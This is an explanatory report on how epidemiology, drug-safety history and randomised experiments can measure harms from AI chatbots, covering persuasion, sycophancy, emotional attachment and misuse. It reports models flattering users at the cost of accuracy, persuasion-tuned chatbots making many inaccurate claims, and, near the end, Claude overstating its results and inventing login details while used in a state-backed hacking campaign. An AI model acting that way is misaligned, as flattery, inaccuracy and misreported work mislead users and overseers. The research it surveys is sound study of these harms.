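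Suppose a serious illness begins in 25 of every 100,000 people each year, and chatbot use doubles the rate to 50. Researchers could follow about 94,000 users and 94,000 non-users for a year, and one in five such studies would still miss the doubling. They would expect about 47 cases among the users and 24 among the non-users. The 94,000 person-years per group comes from dividing the sum of the two rates (0.00075) by the square of their difference (0.00025), then multiplying by 7.84 (the square of 2.80).

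The same formula gives very different answers for larger and smaller effects:

| Rate among users, compared with 25 per 100,000 | Person-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 4,300 |
| 5 times as high | 12,000 |
| Twice as high | 94,000 |
| 1.5 times as high | 310,000 |
| 1.1 times as high | 6.6 million |
| 1.01 times as high | 630 million |

When an exposure raises the rate of cases only slightly, halving that increase roughly quadruples the size of the study needed to detect it. A very large increase can be detected from a handful of cases. *Sample Size Rates*, a teaching handout that reproduces a table from a 1991 handbook on field trials, gives the expected number of cases needed in the unexposed group as 23.5 to detect a doubling of the rate and 1.1 to detect a tenfold rise, though the formula is only a rough guide when the numbers are so small.

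A trial that assigned 1,000 people to use a chatbot for four weeks would provide only 77 person-years of exposure. At a base rate of 25 cases per 100,000 person-years, the expected number of cases is 0.02. Such a trial can measure changes in mood or loneliness, but it can't show whether the chatbot causes a rare illness.

The largest chatbots have enough users for most rows of the table, so the main obstacle is a lack of information. Companies know how much people use their products but usually not who later became ill, and they have no records of people who never signed up. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parikh, McCormick and colleagues compare relying on company data to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In April 2026, they reported that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes.

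### Excess cases and individual causes

If a study does find an excess, epidemiologists usually express it as a relative risk (RR), the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable people without the exposure. When the exposure is the only reason for the difference, the share of exposed cases that are excess is the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

If 150 of 100,000 chatbot users fall ill in a year, and 100 would have fallen ill without the chatbot, the relative risk is 1.5 and one third of the cases are excess. All 150 people have the same illness, and these counts don't show which 50 cases are the excess ones. At a relative risk of 2, half the cases are excess, and at 10, 90 percent are.

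Multiplying this fraction by the proportion of all cases who were exposed gives the excess fraction for the whole population. If heavy chatbot users accounted for 3 percent of US suicides, and their risk was 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, then 1 percent of all suicides would be excess. This is one way to get the hypothetical 490 excess deaths, out of about 1,460 suicides among heavy users. A study of heavy users could detect a 50 percent increase that wouldn't be noticeable in the national total, but the researchers still couldn't identify which deaths were among the 490.

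An attributable fraction of one third does not imply that each exposed patient has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed, as Greenland and Robins (1988) showed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. They distinguish an "excess case", which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from an "etiologic case", in which the exposure contributed to the disease, perhaps only by making it occur earlier. Excess cases are a subset of etiologic cases and may leave out many of them.

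Their main example is a group of veterans exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure, so the attributable fraction is a quarter. The radiation may have caused mutations in six people and left everyone else's risk unchanged, in which case it harmed a quarter of the patients. But it may instead have brought every leukaemia forward by five years. Without the radiation, the six people who fell ill in the last five years of the study would then have still been healthy at its end, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later than they did, though still within the 20 years. In that case the radiation harmed all 24. Both explanations produce the same counts, even in a larger study, so only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could show which is correct.

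If the relative risk is correct, the attributable fraction is the minimum share of cases to which the exposure contributed. The true share could be much higher if the exposure also prevents some cases, as a chatbot might. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the fraction as an individual's probability of causation. In a lawsuit, this error would work against the person claiming harm.

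Whether a study detects a harm can depend on how long it follows people. Rabies once killed everyone who developed symptoms, but as Greenland and Robins point out, all the victims born in 1860 would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the disease caused no excess deaths over that period. Mental illness could pose a more realistic version of this problem. If a chatbot triggered a psychosis at 19 that would otherwise have begun at 24, a ten-year study might not count an excess case, although the patient lost five years of health. For such harms, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the lost time directly, for example as years of life lost.

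### Why exposure to AI is hard to study

All these formulas assume that researchers know who was exposed, to what, and what would have happened to them without the exposure. Parikh and colleagues explain why each of these is harder to establish for AI than for a drug or a pollutant.

Statistics can miss a harm when models change between measurements. Suppose one version of a chatbot doubled the risk of the illness in the earlier example, and the company replaced that version after a month. Over the year, users' risk would be only 8 percent higher than non-users'. A study of annual rates would need about 9.4 million person-years in each group to detect that difference, a hundred times as many as before. If the company published the dates of its updates, researchers could study that month alone, with about 1.1 million users and as many non-users. Frequent updates can therefore help researchers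 who know exactly when they happened, and Parikh and colleagues recommend using such changes as natural experiments.

A chatbot's outputs also differ from user to user, whereas every pill in a packet contains the same dose. Two people may each use the same chatbot for an hour a day, one to discuss tax returns and the other to discuss suicide. The average effect across such users could be close to zero even if the conversations about suicide were dangerous. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of dose unless researchers also know what the conversations were about.

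Non-users are also an imperfect comparison group, because AI can affect them too. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research, between the pollution in a city's air and the amount a particular person breathes in. "Personal" AI exposure is direct use, while "ambient" exposure reaches people whether or not they choose to use AI, for instance through an algorithmically arranged news feed or other people's use. If ambient exposure raised the illness rate among non-users from 25 to 35 per 100,000, and the rate among users was 50, the apparent relative risk would fall from 2 to about 1.4. The study would then need about 300,000 person-years in each group instead of 94,000.

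The hardest problem is probably that people prone to depression may choose to use chatbots more. Suppose that 40 percent of heavy users have a history of depression, compared with 10 percent of other people, and that this history makes a new episode five times as likely. Heavy users would then have new episodes at 1.9 times the rate of other people even if chatbots had no effect. The formula would wrongly attribute nearly half of heavy users' cases to the chatbot. Data on more users would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

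The bias can also run the other way. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73 percent of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Better-educated people tend to be healthier, so a comparison that doesn't account for education could make AI use look protective.

Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would avoid some of these mistakes. Researchers would recruit adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression, then measure their chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires and app logs. They would record new episodes of depression and account for earlier mental health, social and economic circumstances, social media use and friendships. Excluding diagnosed adolescents would reduce the selection problem, but some participants might already be developing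 depression. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of the chatbot from those of whatever it replaced, such as sleep or time with friends.

### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

Epidemiologists rarely have one study good enough to settle a question, so they weigh different kinds of evidence together. Many still use a list by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. His *The Environment and Disease* (1965) proposed nine "viewpoints" from which to examine an association before calling it causal. He considered none of them indispensable or conclusive, and did not intend them as a checklist. He wrote that, for practical purposes, the decisive question was whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurs.

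| Viewpoint | Question | Could evidence about AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the relative risk large? | Possibly for rare harms, but not for a small rise in a common one |
| Consistency | Do studies of different kinds agree? | Yes, if they don't all share the same bias |
| Specificity | Is the association confined to particular people and harms? | Seldom, because depression, fraud and changes of opinion have many causes |
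| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Partly, because logs show when people used a chatbot but illness often begins gradually |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Companies can measure use precisely, but people who are already ill may use chatbots more |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, since a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could strengthen it |
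| Coherence | Does the claim fit other known facts? | Yes for a small effect on suicide, but the fall in US deaths from 2022 to 2024 makes a large net increase less likely |
| Experiment | Does the harm fall when the exposure stops? | Yes, because companies can change a feature for randomly chosen users |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | Only loosely, for example through comparisons with social media |

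Hill put strength first because a large effect is hard to explain away. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and any other explanation would have required an unnoticed habit closely tied to smoking. Smokers' death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice that of non-smokers. Hill believed that smoking contributed there too, but admitted that diet or lack of exercise could explain this difference more easily than the one in lung cancer. Many plausible effects of AI would be similarly small.

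Studies can consistently find the same result and still be misleading if they share a bias. Hill described a study that asked patients awaiting surgery about recent crises at home. Someone with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital at once, even during a crisis, while someone with a hernia may postpone the operation. Ulcer patients would therefore report more recent crises than hernia patients even if crises did not cause ulcers, and repeating the study would give the same misleading result. Surveys that keep finding heavy chatbot users to be lonelier than other people could have the same flaw.

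Harms from AI are easier to test by experiment than harms from smoking. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke, but a company can randomly give half its users a more cautious version of a chatbot and compare the two groups. Random assignment would address the problem that vulnerable people may choose to use chatbots more, because they would be about equally common in both groups. The experiment would not measure the total effect of chatbots, since both groups would still be using one. The company would also need information about users' health, which conversation logs provide only indirectly.

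Researchers would not have to identify the mechanism before attributing a harm. Hill recalled a nickel refinery in South Wales where 16 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer over ten years, when one death was expected from national rates. Another eleven died of nasal sinus cancer, when less than one death was expected. No one had identified the substance responsible, but Hill saw no reason to hesitate in calling this a grave industrial hazard.

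### Thalidomide, DES and rofecoxib

Doctors discovered the harms of thalidomide and DES through rare injuries, and had far more trouble detecting the harm of rofecoxib, which caused extra cases of a common disease. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Some of their babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs, a defect most doctors had never seen. In 1961 William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany independently connected the defects with the drug, and its German manufacturer withdrew it that November. Even with such a distinctive injury, the discovery took four years, and the drug harmed thousands of children.

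The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, took much longer to appear. From the 1940s doctors prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and it caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, often in their late teens or early twenties. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy young women.

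A delay of about two decades did not prevent the discovery, because this cancer was almost unknown in women so young. With a base rate near zero, the relative risk is very large and a few cases are enough to reveal it. The attributable fraction is also close to 100 percent, so evidence that the drug can cause the injury is nearly enough to show that it did so in a particular exposed patient. A South Korean Supreme Court judgment discussed in *Epidemiological evidence in law* similarly distinguishes "specific" diseases, which have one clear cause, from "non-specific" diseases, which have many.

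Heart attacks belong to the second group. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, was on the market from May 1999 to September 2004, and over 80 million people took it. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, the APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Applied to all 80 million users, that rate gives 1.3 million extra events. The total is probably too high, since many people took the drug for much less time than the trial's patients, but even a small fraction of it would be a very large harm. A doctor who saw one of those heart attacks had little reason to suspect a painkiller, because heart attacks are common among people old enough to need painkillers regularly.

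Voluntary reports from doctors and patients were of little help. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructed what the World Health Organization's database contained over time. The first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug went on sale. The reports did not meet the test for a safety signal until the last quarter of 2004, when the drug had already left the market. A safety signal is information that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. By then the reports were at least twice as frequent as expected, even allowing for chance. By 2006 this measure of reports relative to the expected number had risen from about 3 to 48. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted many of the later reports, so a rise in reports does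 not necessarily mean that more people were harmed.

Hospital records might have revealed the problem sooner if researchers had known which drugs and disease to examine. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a retrospective study of two Boston hospitals, found that heart attack admissions were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. Hospital stays for heart attacks were 18.5 percent higher while rofecoxib and a related drug, celecoxib, were both on sale, and the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. A drop after withdrawal is the sort of evidence Hill meant by "experiment." But the researchers already knew what to examine when they did the study. In 2000, an unusual number of heart attacks at two hospitals would have been one of many fluctuations with no obvious cause.

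Most of the mental health harms that people fear from chatbots resemble rofecoxib's, because depression and suicide are common and have many causes. Delusions about a chatbot seem more distinctive and may help doctors notice cases, as the limb defects did with thalidomide, but they are weaker evidence of cause than those defects were. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and other technology of their time, so a chatbot could change the content of a delusion without making psychosis more common. If chatbots affect children's development, the delay might be as long as with DES, but without a rare injury to point to the cause.

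Misuse could resemble either type. A modest rise in ordinary scams would be like the extra heart attacks. A type of attack that nobody had managed without AI would be more like the limb defects, if investigators could show that AI had made it possible.

Persuasion is usually harder to detect than any of the three drugs' effects, because nobody records changes of mind the way hospitals record heart attacks. A false story that a chatbot invented might be an exception, because researchers could look for its particular details in what people later believed. For ordinary opinions, researchers have to create a record by asking people what they think before and after a conversation with a chatbot, then comparing any change with the change in people who didn't have one.

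## Experiments on persuasion and emotional effects

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots. With a large sample, the groups start out similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so any later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from what the researchers varied. These experiments provide the best evidence that chatbots can change opinions or feelings, but their results apply directly only to the people, models and time spans studied. Most of the experiments lasted between a few minutes and four weeks.

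### How far one conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In a typical version of the experiment, their opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

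Conversation itself seemed to help, as it was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about issues, probably because people hold their views of candidates more firmly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before real elections. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. The chatbots slightly strengthened the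 views of people who already agreed and had a larger effect on opponents. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported a shift of almost four points, and Petrova (2025) wrote in *AI can change political opinions* that about a third of it remained weeks later. The researchers saw similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia cautioned that real campaigns might not have the same effect, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

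A later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

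| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the issues again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer statistically detectable.

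In that last result, the human persuaders may have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Their confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with one as large as the AI's. A null result is informative only if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

### More claims, less accuracy

Chatbots' persuasiveness depended mainly on how many factual claims they made. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

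Training for persuasion also increased the effect. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign would therefore not need the largest models. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training added only about 1.6 points, and information about the individual user added 0.4.

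The most persuasive set-ups also tended to be the least accurate. Across all the experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

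False claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Telling the AI to make up information slightly increased the share of false claims but did not increase persuasion. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only matched the coached debaters' persuasiveness.

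The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the other side had lied or made things up, so listeners were a poor safeguard. The inaccuracies may also favour one side. In a commentary on the Nature experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that gaps in models' knowledge can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful."

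The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether persuasive AI leaves voters better or worse informed depends on how accurate its claims are compared with the leaflets, posts and speeches they would otherwise have seen.

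### Opinions and actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, that tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

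Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably win more petition signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and it was not significant in the second experiment either. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for winning signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The chatbot mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who did. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise existing supporters and overstate its ability to change how opponents act.

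Signing a petition and donating part of a small bonus both take little effort. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of £1 to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the offer with another £1 and could not detect an effect of either conversation.

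### From the laboratory to an election

Suppose a campaign uses chatbots to win votes, and a conversation shifts vote intention by 3 percentage points. The campaign reaches 10 percent of voters, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until election day. Across the electorate, the effect is 3 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.12 percentage points, or 12 in every 10,000 voters changing sides.

If 0.12 percent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 0.24 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If 0.12 percent of those voters, about 6,000 people, had switched from Biden to Donald Trump, the margin would have moved by about 12,000 votes, just enough to reverse the result.

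Polls could not reveal an effect as small as 0.12 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.12-point change between two polls, each would need about 2.7 million respondents. Even then, differences in who agrees to answer would cause errors much larger than the effect.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for an electorate the size of Georgia's. Reversing the 2020 result there would have required 5,890 voters to switch candidates.

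| Change to the assumptions | Effect in percentage points | People changing sides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10% × 40% = 0.12 | 6,000 |
| The conversations happen just before the vote | 3 × 10% × 100% = 0.30 | 15,000 |
| They happen five to ten months before it | 3 × 10% × 14% = 0.042 | 2,100 |
| Only a third of the stated shift turns into votes | 1 × 10% × 40% = 0.04 | 2,000 |
| The campaign reaches 1 percent of voters | 3 × 1% × 40% = 0.012 | 600 |
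| A rival's chatbots reach 8 percent | 3 × (10% − 8%) × 40% = 0.024 | 1,200 |
| A slanted public chatbot reaches half of voters but shifts them less | 1 × 50% × 40% = 0.20 | 10,000 |

The 3-point shift is probably too high an estimate for votes in a national election. In the US experiment, participants rated how likely they were to support a candidate, and someone who moves from 20 to 24 on such a scale will usually vote the same way as before. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), reviewed 49 field experiments of human campaigning in the United States, and their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Chatbots may do better than canvassers and leaflets, but they may not keep their whole laboratory effect. They might instead gain votes by getting existing supporters to the polls, as the petition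 results suggest. Each extra supporter who turns out moves the margin by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches from the opponent.

The least certain number is how many voters would be reached. Conversations in the 2026 contest lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that campaigns can easily get voters to talk for so long, and point out that messaging platforms may block automated accounts. A popular chatbot wouldn't have this difficulty, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If its answers favoured a candidate, it could reach far more voters than a campaign, though those answers would probably be less persuasive than those of a model instructed to persuade.

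Assuming that 40 percent of the effect persists is reasonable for a conversation about a month before the vote. That figure is close to the result for GPT-4o and slightly above the one-third that remained in the US election study. The follow-up after five to ten months suggests that about 14 percent persists that long. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

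Most persuasion experiments leave out opponents' responses. If two rival campaigns use equally good chatbots and reach the same number of people, their effects on the result roughly cancel, even though many voters have changed their minds. Opponents can also attack the chatbot itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive to those who saw it as politically biased. In research so far, labeling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive.

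An AI conversation may also replace one with a human canvasser. The relevant effect is then the difference between the two, which was about 6 points immediately after the conversation in the experiments with professional canvassers.

### What influence campaigns have achieved

Evidence from real campaigns mostly concerns how many people saw the material. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that combined ChatGPT with traditional tactics (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know its purpose. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen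 outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but the campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to attract little attention.

An official denial is good evidence that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. ChatGPT's contribution is also hard to determine, because forgers and fake journalists existed long before chatbots. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so its reports can't show how common such campaigns are overall.

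Researchers who looked for AI's influence on the 2024 elections found little. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no clear evidence that such material had changed a result. This is good evidence against the idea that successful fakes were widespread, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a tenth of a percentage point, which would have been too small to detect in the results. A count of viral posts also misses private conversations. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to exchange text messages with voters.

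A campaign could measure its own chatbot's effect much more easily than an outsider could find it in national polls. It could choose at random which voters receive the chatbot's messages and survey both groups afterwards. If the conversations shifted votes by 3 points and 40 percent of the effect lasted, the groups would differ by 1.2 points, and about 27,000 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. This assumes that everyone who received the messages had the conversation. If only one in ten replied, the difference would shrink to 0.12 points and the study would again need millions of people.

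### Flattery, loneliness and attachment

Experiments on emotional effects are smaller and their results more mixed. The clearest harmful effect comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

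*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes an experiment in which 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to, which is relevant to the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The researchers measured what people intended to do, so the experiments can't show how many fewer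 apologies people made.

The best-known longer trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. After controlling for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

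News reports often emphasise another finding, that the heaviest users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so this comparison wasn't randomised, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

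In a UK trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of an AI model's relationship-seeking behavior. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes how they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behavior, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

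The warm versions were at first 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. People who talked to a warm version also showed more attachment. Averaged over the month, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew with time. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and models released in 2025 were typically on the warm side of the scale. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health.

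Some of this trial's null results are precise enough to be informative. On average, participants found warm versions 0.2 points more helpful than cold ones, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3, so a difference of 5 points is very unlikely.

Two other trials found less cause for concern. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks, the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots quickly replaced the desire for human company.

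In the other trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some of them, the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations or on their answers to a long questionnaire. Participants' sense of closeness to the AI changed more with repeated use than with this personal information. Everyone used a chatbot, so, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, there was no unexposed group for comparing the changes over time.

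Chatbots built for treatment can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those with access to Therabot had improved more than those on a waiting list. Some of the difference may come from attention and expectation, because staff monitored the conversations and people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The result can't be assumed to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody monitors, but it shows that talking to an AI about depression is not harmful in itself.

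### What short trials leave out

Parikh and colleagues compare such experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Four weeks may be long enough for attachment to begin, but not for a friendship to lapse or for a teenager to grow up with an AI companion. The models tested also become outdated quickly. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, and the UK trial used a 2024 version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model.

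Trials of this size are far too small to measure rare, severe outcomes such as psychosis and suicide.

Researchers must also keep participants safe, so their experiments leave out some of the most worrying conversations. For example, they could not ethically assign someone in a suicidal crisis to a chatbot that might agree with that person. In a pilot for the relationship-advice trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main study. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout. These were the right decisions, but they mean the results describe a safer chatbot, and probably a less vulnerable user, than some of those outside the experiments.

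A small rise in average distress can substantially increase the number of people in severe distress. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and the 2.3 percent of people more than two standard deviations above the average need urgent help. If chatbots raised everyone's distress by a tenth of a standard deviation, that share would grow to 2.9 percent, an increase of about a quarter. A trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects three times as large, which is normal for a psychology experiment. Such a trial could just as easily miss a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation.

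Researchers studying effects over a year or more have had to give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and linked sustained AI companionship with lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the people who didn't respond again, but no adjustment can show for certain how those people were doing. People whose friendships were already failing may also have kept using the service for longer, in which case the loneliness would have come first.

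## Evidence on whether AI helps people cause harm

The persuasion experiments compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who did not. A criminal investigation has no comparison group. Investigators may learn that an attacker used AI, but to establish misuse uplift they also need to know how the attacker would have managed without it.

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to translate a scam e-mail into Japanese. The transcript would look the same whether he would otherwise have given up or paid a translator $50. AI made the crime possible in the first case, but only saved him $50 and perhaps a day in the second.

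Uplift can also come from volume alone. Suppose an attacker breaks into one in every hundred companies he tries, with or without AI. If AI lets him try ten times as many companies in a week, he will break into ten times as many without becoming more skilful.

### What an attack reveals about the attacker's tools

AI developers sometimes publish accounts of criminals and spies they caught using their products. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described a campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although Claude sometimes overstated its results or made up login details.

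A state-backed group's use of Claude in an attack campaign is good evidence that AI can do much of an attacker's labour. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because the group could probably have hired people to do the same work. Anthropic could read the group's conversations with Claude, but nobody could rerun the campaign without Claude to see how far the group would have got.

Like OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns, these reports cover only misuse the developer noticed. The number of banned accounts can therefore rise because misuse has grown or because the company has become better at finding it.

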